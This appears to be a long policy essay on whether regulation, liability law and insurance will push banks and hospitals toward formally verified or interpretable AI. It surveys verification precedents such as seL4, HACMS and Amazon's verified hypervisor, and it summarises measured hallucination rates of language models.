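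RATP, the Paris transit operator, is the best precedent for the view that demand for reliability will reward verifiable AI, because it wanted proof and kept paying for it. But RATP had an engineering department that could judge proofs, and it had seen an unsafe system pass its tests, a combination few banks share.

Aircraft manufacturers face stricter regulators, who must approve flight software and whose standards call for extremely thorough testing of the most critical programs. A 2011 supplement to the main standard lets manufacturers replace some tests with mathematical proofs, though it doesn't require them to. Airbus had already begun doing this for some tests of small program units on the A380. In 2003, Astrée, an analyser built by French academics, showed that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the A340 could not produce errors such as a division by zero. The analysis took under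 an hour and a half on an ordinary PC. It covered a narrow set of faults and did not establish that the aircraft would respond properly to the pilot.

### The secure computers few people bought

The US government once tried to create a market for verified software. In 1983 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of security ratings for commercial computer systems. The highest rating, A1, required a formal demonstration that the system's design satisfied a mathematical security policy, such as keeping secret files from users without clearance. A planned higher rating would have extended the proof to the code, but it appeared in the final version only as a speculative passage.

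Vendors did not move from the easy ratings to the harder ones as the market grew, as officials had assumed they would. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, of which four were at A1 and 60 were at C2 or B1, two of the lower ratings. Lipner blames the shortage of highly rated systems largely on limited demand from government and other buyers. In 1990 he cancelled an A1 candidate at the computer company DEC because it would have lost money.

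Honeywell's system was the first to reach A1, and the original version sold fewer than 30 copies. When the company considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% over the rating below. Honeywell stopped using formal methods on the product.

Part of the trouble was that evaluations could take years, and by the time a secure system reached the market, ordinary ones had overtaken it. DEC's product let many users share one central computer just as customers were moving to individual workstations, and it didn't support Ethernet. US export restrictions limited sales, which kept prices high. Government departments often asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived or weakened the requirement, so their revealed demand was much weaker than their stated demand.

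Demand from banks didn't sustain the market either. Banks worried more about people altering their records than about people reading them, so the military's system of clearances was of little use to them.

A compulsory rule did have an effect, at a lower level of assurance. In 1987, US policy began requiring agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated at least C2, which involved no formal proof. The number of completed evaluations rose, peaking at 17 in 1994. Vendors submitted their standard products for evaluation, so buyers could comply without giving anything up. The rule may not have improved security much, since by the late 1990s researchers were finding that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others.

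### What a verified kernel cost

DARPA, the US military's research agency, later made a more impressive case for proof. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), professional hackers first took remote control of a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Researchers then rebuilt the critical software using formal methods. According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the hackers failed in every later test, even when the researchers let them run their own code with full privileges on the part of the computer that handled the camera. DARPA's *HACMS* describes one test in which two pilots sat in the helicopter while it flew under attack.

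The computer's partitions relied on seL4, a microkernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Because seL4 could confine the camera software, nobody had to verify that software or the copy of Linux it ran on.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein et al. (2014) give an unusually full account of the effort that went into the seL4 microkernel. Writing the code took 2.2 person-years. Proving that it met its specification took another 20.5, including nine spent on general tools and proof libraries.

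| | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, including the new proof tools | 22.7 | $362 |
| Estimate for a second verified kernel | 8 | $127 |
| Industry rule of thumb for a high security certification | not given | $1,000 |

A standard formula estimated that a similar kernel without any proof would take four person-years, so the second verified kernel would take about twice as much work. The comparison with certified software favors seL4, because the $1,000 covers commercial certification, which the research group behind seL4 didn't have to go through. Still, verification found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that early use of the kernel had uncovered.

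Size is a bigger obstacle than the price per line. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports that the seL4 proof has more than 20 lines for every line of C, and that effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. If that held at any size, a program 100 times the size of seL4 would need 10,000 times the effort, or about 110,000 person-years, not counting work on the tools. Engineers avoid this by dividing programs into separate parts, as HACMS did, but some programs are harder to divide.

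Changes to verified software also take a lot of work. Klein et al. report that small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three more days to verify. A redesign of the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next took nine person-months to prove correct. That much work would be tolerable for a train controller that stays the same for 20 years, but a serious problem for a product that competes on monthly updates.

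HACMS shows that proof can work on a real vehicle, but it is weak evidence of a market. Public money paid for it, including $18 million over four and a half years for the aircraft team alone, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Congress later told the Defense Department to study the methods but did not require it to buy them. DARPA says the tools have since reached parts of government and the defence and commercial industries, but does not say how many organisations use them. In 2024 its director was still trying to persuade a military maintenance conference that enough of the technology was "ready for real-world use" (Collins Aerospace, 2024), which suggests that military buyers were not already demanding it.

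### Amazon proves its own software

Amazon's use of verified software is harder to explain if companies pay for proof only when forced to. Its cloud business rents out virtual machines, so rival companies' programs may run on the same physical computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In 2026, Amazon began running a formally verified component of its hypervisor on every server that uses its Graviton5 chip. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that all access to customers' data, including by the rest of the hypervisor, has to go through this component.

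The models and proofs for EC2's isolation engine run to about 330,000 lines, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* compares this in scale to seL4. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but not yet the management of plug-in devices or all interrupt handling. They also assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine code, work correctly.

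Amazon had used lighter methods since 2011. Its engineers wrote mathematical models of their storage and database services and had a program search the possible sequences of events for faults. In one database, they found a bug that took at least 35 steps to trigger, which ordinary tests were unlikely to find.

In the announcement, Saidi mentions no regulator or contract that required the hypervisor proof. Amazon's reason for the proof was presumably much the same as Intel's. A leak between customers could damage confidence in Amazon's whole cloud business, and one proof protects every server that runs the component. The company also advertises the result, so it must expect some customers to care. It is unknown whether any would pay more for a verified hypervisor, because Amazon put it on all Graviton5 machines and customers had no unverified version of the same service to choose.

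### Credit scores and opaque models

Credit scoring is the closest precedent because lenders could use either an interpretable or an opaque model for the same job. An interpretable model offers less assurance than a verified one, because an auditor can follow its decisions but nobody has proved them correct.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions often gain nothing from opaque models. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as the number of missed payments, a carefully built simple model tends to do as well as a complicated one. In one of Rudin's examples, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

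Rudin also doubts explanations added after an opaque model has made its decision. If the explanation always matched the model, a lender could use the explanation and discard the model. If it sometimes doesn't, some applicants get the wrong reasons.

Rudin argues that opaque models sell because secrecy is profitable. A company can charge for a formula nobody else can see, but it would struggle to charge for three short rules. It may also bear none of the harm when a score is wrong.

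In 2018, FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, held a contest in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. They received data on about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on repayments. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which scored factors such as missed payments and recent credit enquiries separately, then combined the scores into an overall risk. The team reported that the model was as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. FICO gave the entry a special award, though not the main prize.

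The contest is good evidence that an opaque model may have no advantage on data like FICO's. But those data already summarized each applicant's credit history in 23 measures, one of which was itself an estimate of risk, so much of the difficult work was done before the contest began. The contest therefore provides little evidence about models that work from raw bank transactions, and even less about models that work from letters.

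Many lenders have chosen models that are harder to interpret. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is easy with a traditional scorecard because each answer adds or subtracts a visible number of points. Companies such as Upstart and Zest AI sell machine-learning models with far more inputs. Lenders that use such models commonly work out the reasons afterwards by estimating how much each input moved the score.

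They argue that more data reveals good borrowers whom a scorecard would turn away, and that small gains add up. For a lender with $10 billion in loans, reducing annual losses by 0.1 percentage points would save $10 million a year. Rudin would answer that a better interpretable model might save the same amount, and the FICO contest suggests that this is sometimes true. But the lender would have to find someone to build that model, while a vendor already offers the opaque one. Traditional scorecards remain in wide use, so neither approach has replaced the other, but a duty to give reasons has not been enough to make lenders insist on interpretable models.

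### When has proof found a buyer?

There is stronger evidence that proof sells where the seller pays for failures than that it sells where a certifier requires it. One might expect it to be rare outside these two cases.

| Case | Did a certifier require proof? | Who stood to lose from a failure? | How far proof spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's processors | No | Intel | Routine in chip design |
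| Paris metro | No, but a standard recommended it | RATP and its passengers | Many of RATP's systems, fewer suppliers |
| Airbus flight software | No, but proof could replace some tests | Airbus, airlines and passengers | Selected programs and faults |
| Secure military computers | Only for the top rating | The government | Four evaluations in 15 years |
| HACMS vehicles | No | The armed forces | Demonstrations and some later use |
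| Amazon's hypervisor | No | Amazon and its customers | A core component on one family of servers |

Only one certifier in the table, the one behind the Orange Book, demanded formal proof, and buyers mostly avoided the rating that required it. Aviation authorities have done more to encourage proof without ever requiring it, because their testing rules are so demanding that a manufacturer can save money by using proof instead. This suggests that an AI regulator might create more demand for proof by requiring expensive evidence and accepting proof as a cheaper way to provide it than by setting up a top-level certificate that customers can ignore.

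Buyers with a lot to lose don't always choose the more reliable product. The US government had a great deal to lose from leaked secrets and still bought the less secure computers. One likely reason is that the official choosing a computer would be blamed for a late or overpriced system, while a leak might never be discovered. Intel and Amazon, by contrast, decide how to check their own products, and each company both pays for the proofs and bears the losses from bugs. A hospital department buying software with the hospital's money may behave more like the government.

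RATP is the main counterexample to the idea that buyers choose verification only when forced to. It went further than the standard required and carried on when procurement law made this harder. But like Intel and Amazon, it was proving a fairly small, stable piece of technology with a clear specification. All three could spread the cost over millions of chips, years of train journeys or a large number of servers. A bank that rewrites its lending policy every quarter would get less use out of each proof.

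These are the famous cases, and most of them are successes. Intel's example can make the move from an expensive error to formal proof seem more automatic than it was. Makers of cars, medical devices and banking software have also paid for expensive errors, and a fair test would count how many of them then turned to formal proof.

The precedents are a poor guide to today's AI market because proof used to depend on scarce specialists. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) suggests that AI may let engineers repeat what HACMS did "faster and cheaper". If so, projects that once made no commercial sense could become worthwhile.

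The other difference is less encouraging for replacement systems, because choosing one can mean giving up capabilities. RATP chose between a proved train controller and a tested one, and either could drive the train. A bank that chooses a rule engine over a language model gives up most of the tasks the model could do. Of the earlier markets, only the Orange Book market involved a similar trade-off. Buyers could choose a verified system with fewer features or a newer one that did more, and they generally chose the newer one.

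HACMS and Amazon avoided the trade-off by putting a small verified component in charge of a larger unverified one. The helicopter kept its ordinary camera software, and seL4 blocked that software from reaching the controls. This is closer to a verified check than to a replacement system, although it solves an easier problem. A kernel can stop a program from reading the wrong part of memory without interpreting the program's output, whereas a check on a mortgage chatbot has to interpret what the chatbot told the customer.

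## What regulation, liability law and insurance ask of buyers

Banks and hospitals would have a reason to pay for proof, as aircraft makers do, if the law made unverifiable software costly, either by demanding a lot of evidence before use or by making firms pay for errors afterwards. So far the law does only a little of each. American and European rules call for testing, documentation, human oversight and sometimes an explanation, but none of the main ones requires a mathematical proof. Insurers are also adding pressure, mostly by reserving the right not to cover AI at all.

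### The US guidance that leaves out language models

From 2011, American banks managed their statistical models under guidance called SR 11-7. It defined a model so broadly that banks were unsure which of their tools it covered, and it called for a review of each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no timetable for reviews, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will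 not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Ordinary statistical models and other machine learning remain covered.

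Of the invented bank's mortgage software, the guidance probably covers only the interpretable scoring model, because it rests on statistics. Even that model might be excluded if it is very simple, since the definition covers only "complex" methods. The guidance does not cover the rule engine that applies a minimum down payment or the chatbot built on a language model. This is odd because the agencies expect the bank to validate a model that an auditor can follow, but the guidance contains no such expectation for a language model, whose workings nobody can follow.

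The exclusions make both rule engines and language models cheaper to use, but probably not equally, because rule engines were never very hard to validate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article that otherwise raises concerns about the change, accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing their deployment. So if the new guidance shifts any purchases, it probably shifts them towards language models.

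Even for the models it covers, the guidance describes checks that fall well short of proof. Experts who are independent enough to object should examine the model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validating it, provided it takes extra care. A formal proof would be good evidence about the design, but the bank would still have to check outcomes, because proving that software follows the lending policy doesn't show that borrowers will repay.

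Several commentators argue that the exclusion is narrower than it looks. The Federal Reserve document warns that supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices, and that banks should choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Sullivan & Cromwell also conclude that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for managing risk. An opinion piece in American Banker predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its AI agents and who challenges the results. A second American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology changes, which would make any fixed framework unworkable.

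This reading of the law seems right, but a general duty to manage risk does little to increase demand for verifiable AI, because the bank can choose the cheapest controls its examiner will accept.

The agencies could still ask for more. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

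### What examiners look for instead

The OCC itself filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it published a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the framework. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI, adopted after an executive order.

The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure increase, whatever the technology. In its example, a rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A rule engine would therefore not qualify for lighter controls just because it is simple. That is reasonable, since a short program with access to the payment system can do a lot of damage if someone gets a rule wrong.

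Verifiability can still help a bank answer some of the examiners' questions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists explainability and reversibility among the factors in a system's risk rating. It also describes how a bank may document, before deployment, which data an agent can use, what it may do and when a person must step in. A list of permitted actions is a partial specification, and a bank that has written one could buy a verified check to enforce it.

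The framework's more familiar control is human oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" means someone approves an output before the bank uses it, and "human-on-the-loop" means someone watches the system and can intervene. The OCC used the first method for the framework itself. Its staff prepared the text with help from AI, and a human then reviewed and approved it. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

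Bank supervisors have nonetheless been asking more questions about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become a subject of routine bank examinations. By October, three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which help banks cope with failures rather than prevent them. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers.

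The consequences for a bank that answers badly are less clear. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap them because they could obstruct oversight of AI.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

American credit law is stricter about explanations. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders owe rejected applicants specific reasons. It isn't enough to cite internal policy or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. This duty is binding whichever technology made the decision.

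A language model can write a fluent reason for a refusal, but the reason may have little to do with what produced the decision. This gives the bank grounds to keep the decision itself in a rule engine or scorecard. The bank could still use a language model for all the surrounding work, such as reading payslips or drafting the refusal letter. The duty to give reasons therefore helps keep replacement systems in use for the decision, but doesn't extend their use to other work. Even this protection is partial, because many lenders already use opaque scoring models.

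### The clinician who can look behind the advice

In medicine, software that explains its recommendations can sometimes avoid regulatory review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law to allow some programs that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

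A dosing calculator built from published rules can easily meet the condition by displaying the rule and the patient's measurements. A language model can also display sources and reasoning, but the reasoning it displays may not be how it reached the answer. The exemption therefore rewards software that is easy to check or appears to be. Makers of software outside the exemption generally have to give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually test results, clinical data or a comparison with a device already on the market.

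When a patient is harmed, the test in US malpractice law is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Following a software recommendation is not in itself a defence. A hospital is usually also liable for its employees' negligence. Claims against the software's maker are less predictable, partly because US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use healthcare to illustrate how hard it is to assign responsibility once AI becomes part of a human decision.

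These rules give hospitals a reason to care about errors, but both the FDA's exemption and malpractice law depend on a clinician reading the advice critically. The experiments on deference to AI described earlier suggest that expecting this is optimistic. A hospital that took those experiments seriously might pay for, say, a verified check on drug doses, but this would reduce its liability only to the extent that the check prevented injuries or made the hospital look careful in court.

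### Europe's later and stronger duties

The EU's AI Act comes closer to supporting the optimists' case. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. Uses in critical infrastructure and essential services, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, can qualify. Providers must manage risks, test the system, document it, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that deploy the system must assign competent staff to oversee it. Providers of most standalone systems assess their own compliance.

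Again, a provider can satisfy these duties without a mathematical proof. But the Act treats the bank's options differently than the American guidance does. According to its preamble, the Act isn't meant to cover systems that simply carry out rules defined solely by people. A hand-written lending engine should therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, while a language model that judges loan applications would not be. For that task, at least, European law makes the language model relatively more expensive.

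The extra cost has been delayed. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties six days before they were due to start, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. A bank choosing software today has a year to wait and see whether the deadline moves again.

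The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter sooner, because it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which now expressly include software and AI. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the claimant shows that it is likely. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. In principle, these rules reward assurable designs, because a manufacturer that can show exactly how its system behaved can more easily rebut the presumption.

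The directive does less for the invented bank, because it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial losses. A customer who misses out on a mortgage because of a false answer couldn't use it. The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, so a hospital that only uses the software would feel the effect through prices. CSIS also quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. Few people brought claims under that directive, and fewer won. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal on AI liability.

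### What courts have made firms pay

The best-known award against a company for its chatbot's false statement is small. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved relatives after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay CAD 812, or about US$600. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology.

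Awards of this size give a firm little reason to give up its chatbot. If the chatbot saves $10 of staff time per enquiry, as in the earlier invented example, 60 enquiries would pay for the award. If one conversation in 500 led to such an award, the cost would average $1.20 per conversation. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to this, but most customers who receive a wrong answer never go to a tribunal.

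CSIS misleadingly groups the Air Canada case with three much larger sums as results of AI "confidently generating false content". The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake. Google faces a defamation claim over its AI search summaries, in which the claimant is seeking $110 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case about copying books. None of the three sums is a court award against a business for relying on a model that made something up.

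Claimants have also lost. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that OpenAI had warned users about such errors, which costs much less than building a more reliable system.

Larger awards are likely to come from errors repeated across many customers. If a model gives 10,000 customers the same wrong answer and each is owed $600 in compensation, the total liability is $6 million. Class actions allow customers to bring such claims together, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, may show how willing American courts are to allow this for AI. According to figures from the insurer Testudo, cited by CSIS, the cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This is a poor measure of the risk to a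 bank, because the count started near zero and includes copyright suits against developers.

The most promising legal argument for verified checks comes from a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't carry one. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo it could have saved. This reasoning allowed the court to require a precaution that the industry had not yet adopted.

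A claimant could make the same argument about AI. In the invented example above, a verified check is worth its cost whenever an error does more than $500 of harm. A court would count all of that harm, including harm to strangers. Once such checks were common enough to be a realistic option, a bank that declined to buy one might be in the same position as the owner of the tugboat without a radio.

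But the claimant would have to show that the check would have caught the error, and the court might decide that a second reviewer or a newer language model was the reasonable precaution. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already carry some weight in negligence cases. If so, firms will mostly protect themselves with evidence of orderly risk management, because that is what these standards cover.

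When a court awards damages over a language model's errors, the buyer of the model will usually pay them. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. Under such terms, a bank that spends $1 million a year on a model could recover at most $1 million from the developer, even if the model's errors cost the bank $20 million. The big developers promise to cover customers against intellectual-property claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation. Even large companies report accepting these terms, because only a handful of developers sell the most capable models. Buyers therefore have a financial interest in reliability, though few have yet had to pay much for unreliable models.

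### Insurers start to exclude AI

A firm's insurer may act on the risk before a court does. Most business policies predate the generative AI boom and don't mention the technology, but CSIS reports general agreement that they cover it. Since January 2026, however, insurers have had standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

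Insurers won't necessarily use the exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no current plans to. But the broadest wording, proposed by W.R. Berkley, would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose cover for a claim that merely alleges it used AI.

How the exclusion defines AI matters a great deal for verifiable systems. If the bank used each product to decide on personal loans, the rules would probably treat them like this:

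| Product | US model guidance | EU AI Act | Standard generative-AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule engine | Outside | Outside | Stays insured |
| Interpretable scoring model | Usually inside | Probably high-risk | Stays insured |
| Language model | Outside | High-risk | Could lose cover |
| Language model with a verified check | Outside | High-risk | Could lose cover |
| Program that a language model wrote and proved | Probably outside | Unclear | Unclear |

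An exclusion for generative AI gives replacement systems an advantage that no American banking rule gives them. A bank that adds verified checks doesn't benefit, because it is still using a language model. Berkley's wording might remove the advantage for replacement systems, since a claimant could allege that an interpretable scoring model, or perhaps a rule engine, was AI.

Insurers have reasons for refusing to distinguish between careful and careless users. They often can't see which models a customer runs or whether the promised controls exist, so they face the same lemons problem as the buyers of AI. They also fear that one fault in a language model used by thousands of policyholders could produce thousands of claims at once. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable.

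Assurable designs look easier for insurers to check and less likely to cause many claims at once. An insurer can rerun a machine-checked proof without trusting the customer, and a rule engine written for one bank is unlikely to fail on the same day as another bank's. If insurers charged lower premiums for these designs, buyers would have a financial reason to choose them, as optimists hope.

### Specialist cover rewards testing

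A small specialist insurance market prices some differences between AI systems. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays out if an AI system's performance falls below an accuracy target agreed with the customer. The products it has evaluated and now insures include an AI tool for screening mortgages. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for AI errors, including hallucinations. Beazley's underwriters require customers to answer a set of questions about how they manage AI.

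The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in tying insurance to evidence. It insures AI agents for up to $50 million if they are certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. Its named policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and paid for assurance in order to get insurance. But ElevenLabs sells AI, so its case is better evidence that sellers want a certificate to show their customers than that buyers insist on one. The certificate is also based on repeated testing of agents, and a developer doesn't need a different kind of AI to earn it.

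Insurers show little sign of charging less for verified systems. CSIS says California's insurance commissioner could encourage lower premiums for certified systems, but it cites no insurer that offers them.

Even a generous discount would help some products much more than others. Suppose the bank paid $200,000 a year for AI cover and a verified system earned 20% off, saving $40,000 (both figures are invented). A verified check at $1 per enquiry would cost $10,000 for 10,000 enquiries, a quarter of the discount. Proving something as complicated as a second seL4 kernel would take eight person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that would cost $2.4 million, which the discount would take 60 years to cover.

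Many firms would rather pay for insurance than for better evidence that an AI system is reliable. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly covered generative AI. Like a developer's indemnity, such a policy competes with assurance, and it helps verifiable AI only if the insurer attaches conditions.

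### Slower adoption or safer purchases?

CSIS expects adoption to slow as the standard insurers pull back, arguing that an activity a business cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". Its example is Iranian oil tankers, which could not unload in 2012 after sanctions cut off their insurance. But ports required proof of insurance from every tanker, while nobody requires it from a bank that wants to use a chatbot, and a large bank can absorb routine losses itself. The argument is stronger for small suppliers, whose corporate customers often refuse to deal with uninsured firms.

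The history of cyber insurance also counts against the prediction. Insurers began removing digital risks from standard policies in the 2000s, and the specialist market took about 20 years to mature, but businesses kept connecting their systems to the internet throughout. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI to follow a similar course, and they point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. CSIS replies that AI is spreading too fast for a 20-year wait.

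Cyber insurance gives little reason to expect insurers to push buyers towards assurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market for lessons about AI, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and rarely held customers to their answers. An insurer that demanded proof would have lost customers to competitors that only sent a questionnaire. AI insurers will face the same pressure, although the fear of thousands of simultaneous claims may make them stricter.

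CSIS wants governments to strengthen insurers' position by licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems. The non-profit Fathom, which developed this idea, also paid for the CSIS report. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that will license up to five such organisations from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, but a firm whose AI deployment passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified system's owner is not liable for the risks the verifier examined, unless the claimant proves serious misconduct such as concealment.

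This would be a stronger incentive than anything in the American banking guidance, because it would directly lower a firm's expected legal costs. However, "verification" in these laws means an audit against measurable standards, which a language model with good test results could pass. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil fears that developers will shop around for lenient verifiers, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state will license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they assess. That deals with one conflict of interest, but the verifier would still depend on fees from the firms it judges. It would be harder for those fees to influence the result of a machine-checked proof.

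## Tests of how often language models err and what verification catches

A verified check is worth buying only if the language model makes costly errors and the check removes them without blocking too many good answers. Researchers have measured how often models err and how well checks work, though mostly on models that newer ones have replaced. Error rates depend heavily on whether the model has a source document to work from. In the fullest published test of Amazon's verified check, the software stopped nearly all the wrong answers but also failed to approve most of the right ones.

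### Errors with and without a source document

A model asked an open question has to answer from what it learned in training. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that in 2024, researchers asked publicly available models about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2).

Later models still invent legal sources. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models cited in essay answers. The models invented or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the laws. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that rarely appear in training text, since lawyers presumably quote a statute far more often than any one case. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, hallucinated more often than the other models. Every model did better when the prompt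 included articles of law.

Supplying the text helps less when the model is weak. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that search a collection of legal documents and answer from the passages they find. On questions that required explaining or combining rules, the small model Llama3-8B hallucinated in as many as 46.6% of its answers about European data-protection law and 39.4% about civil law. GPT-5, paired with a keyword search, was the most reliable on these questions. Questions based on a false assumption were particularly hard, because the system had to reject the assumption before answering. Bank customers often ask such questions, for example "since I'm a first-time buyer, I don't need a deposit, right?"

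The lowest rates come from finance. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored supplied data, including US companies' annual filings, and wrote up what they found. Most models had a hallucination rate of zero, and the rest stayed below 5%. But the test counted a statement as a hallucination only if it was true and unsupported by the data, such as one blaming a fall in profit on a real acquisition that the data didn't mention. A misread figure would not count, so a bank can't treat these rates as its total error rate.

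*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* provides the clearest comparison over time, testing how often models invent software packages. All five models did slightly better than the 2024 average of 5.2% for commercial models, although the best rate has barely changed. The ranking depends on whether errors are counted per package named or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package and the lowest per response, largely because it refused 31.5% of the requests.

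These figures suggest that a bank can remove many errors by giving a good model the right document. This is much cheaper than formal verification and competes with it as a way to reduce errors. The figures don't establish a single error rate for regulated work.

### What reviewers catch

The invented bank's reviewers caught 80% of the model's errors. Real reviewers can do much worse when the rules are complicated. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people who review changes to access policies, the rules for who can open which files in a cloud system. Reviewers were right 39% of the time on the hardest part of the task.

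With a formal summary of the policy, their accuracy rose to 93%. The software works out exactly which requests the policy allows. A language model then simplifies its description of those requests, and the software counts how many requests the simplified version gets right. If the match is too poor, the reviewer sees the exact version instead.

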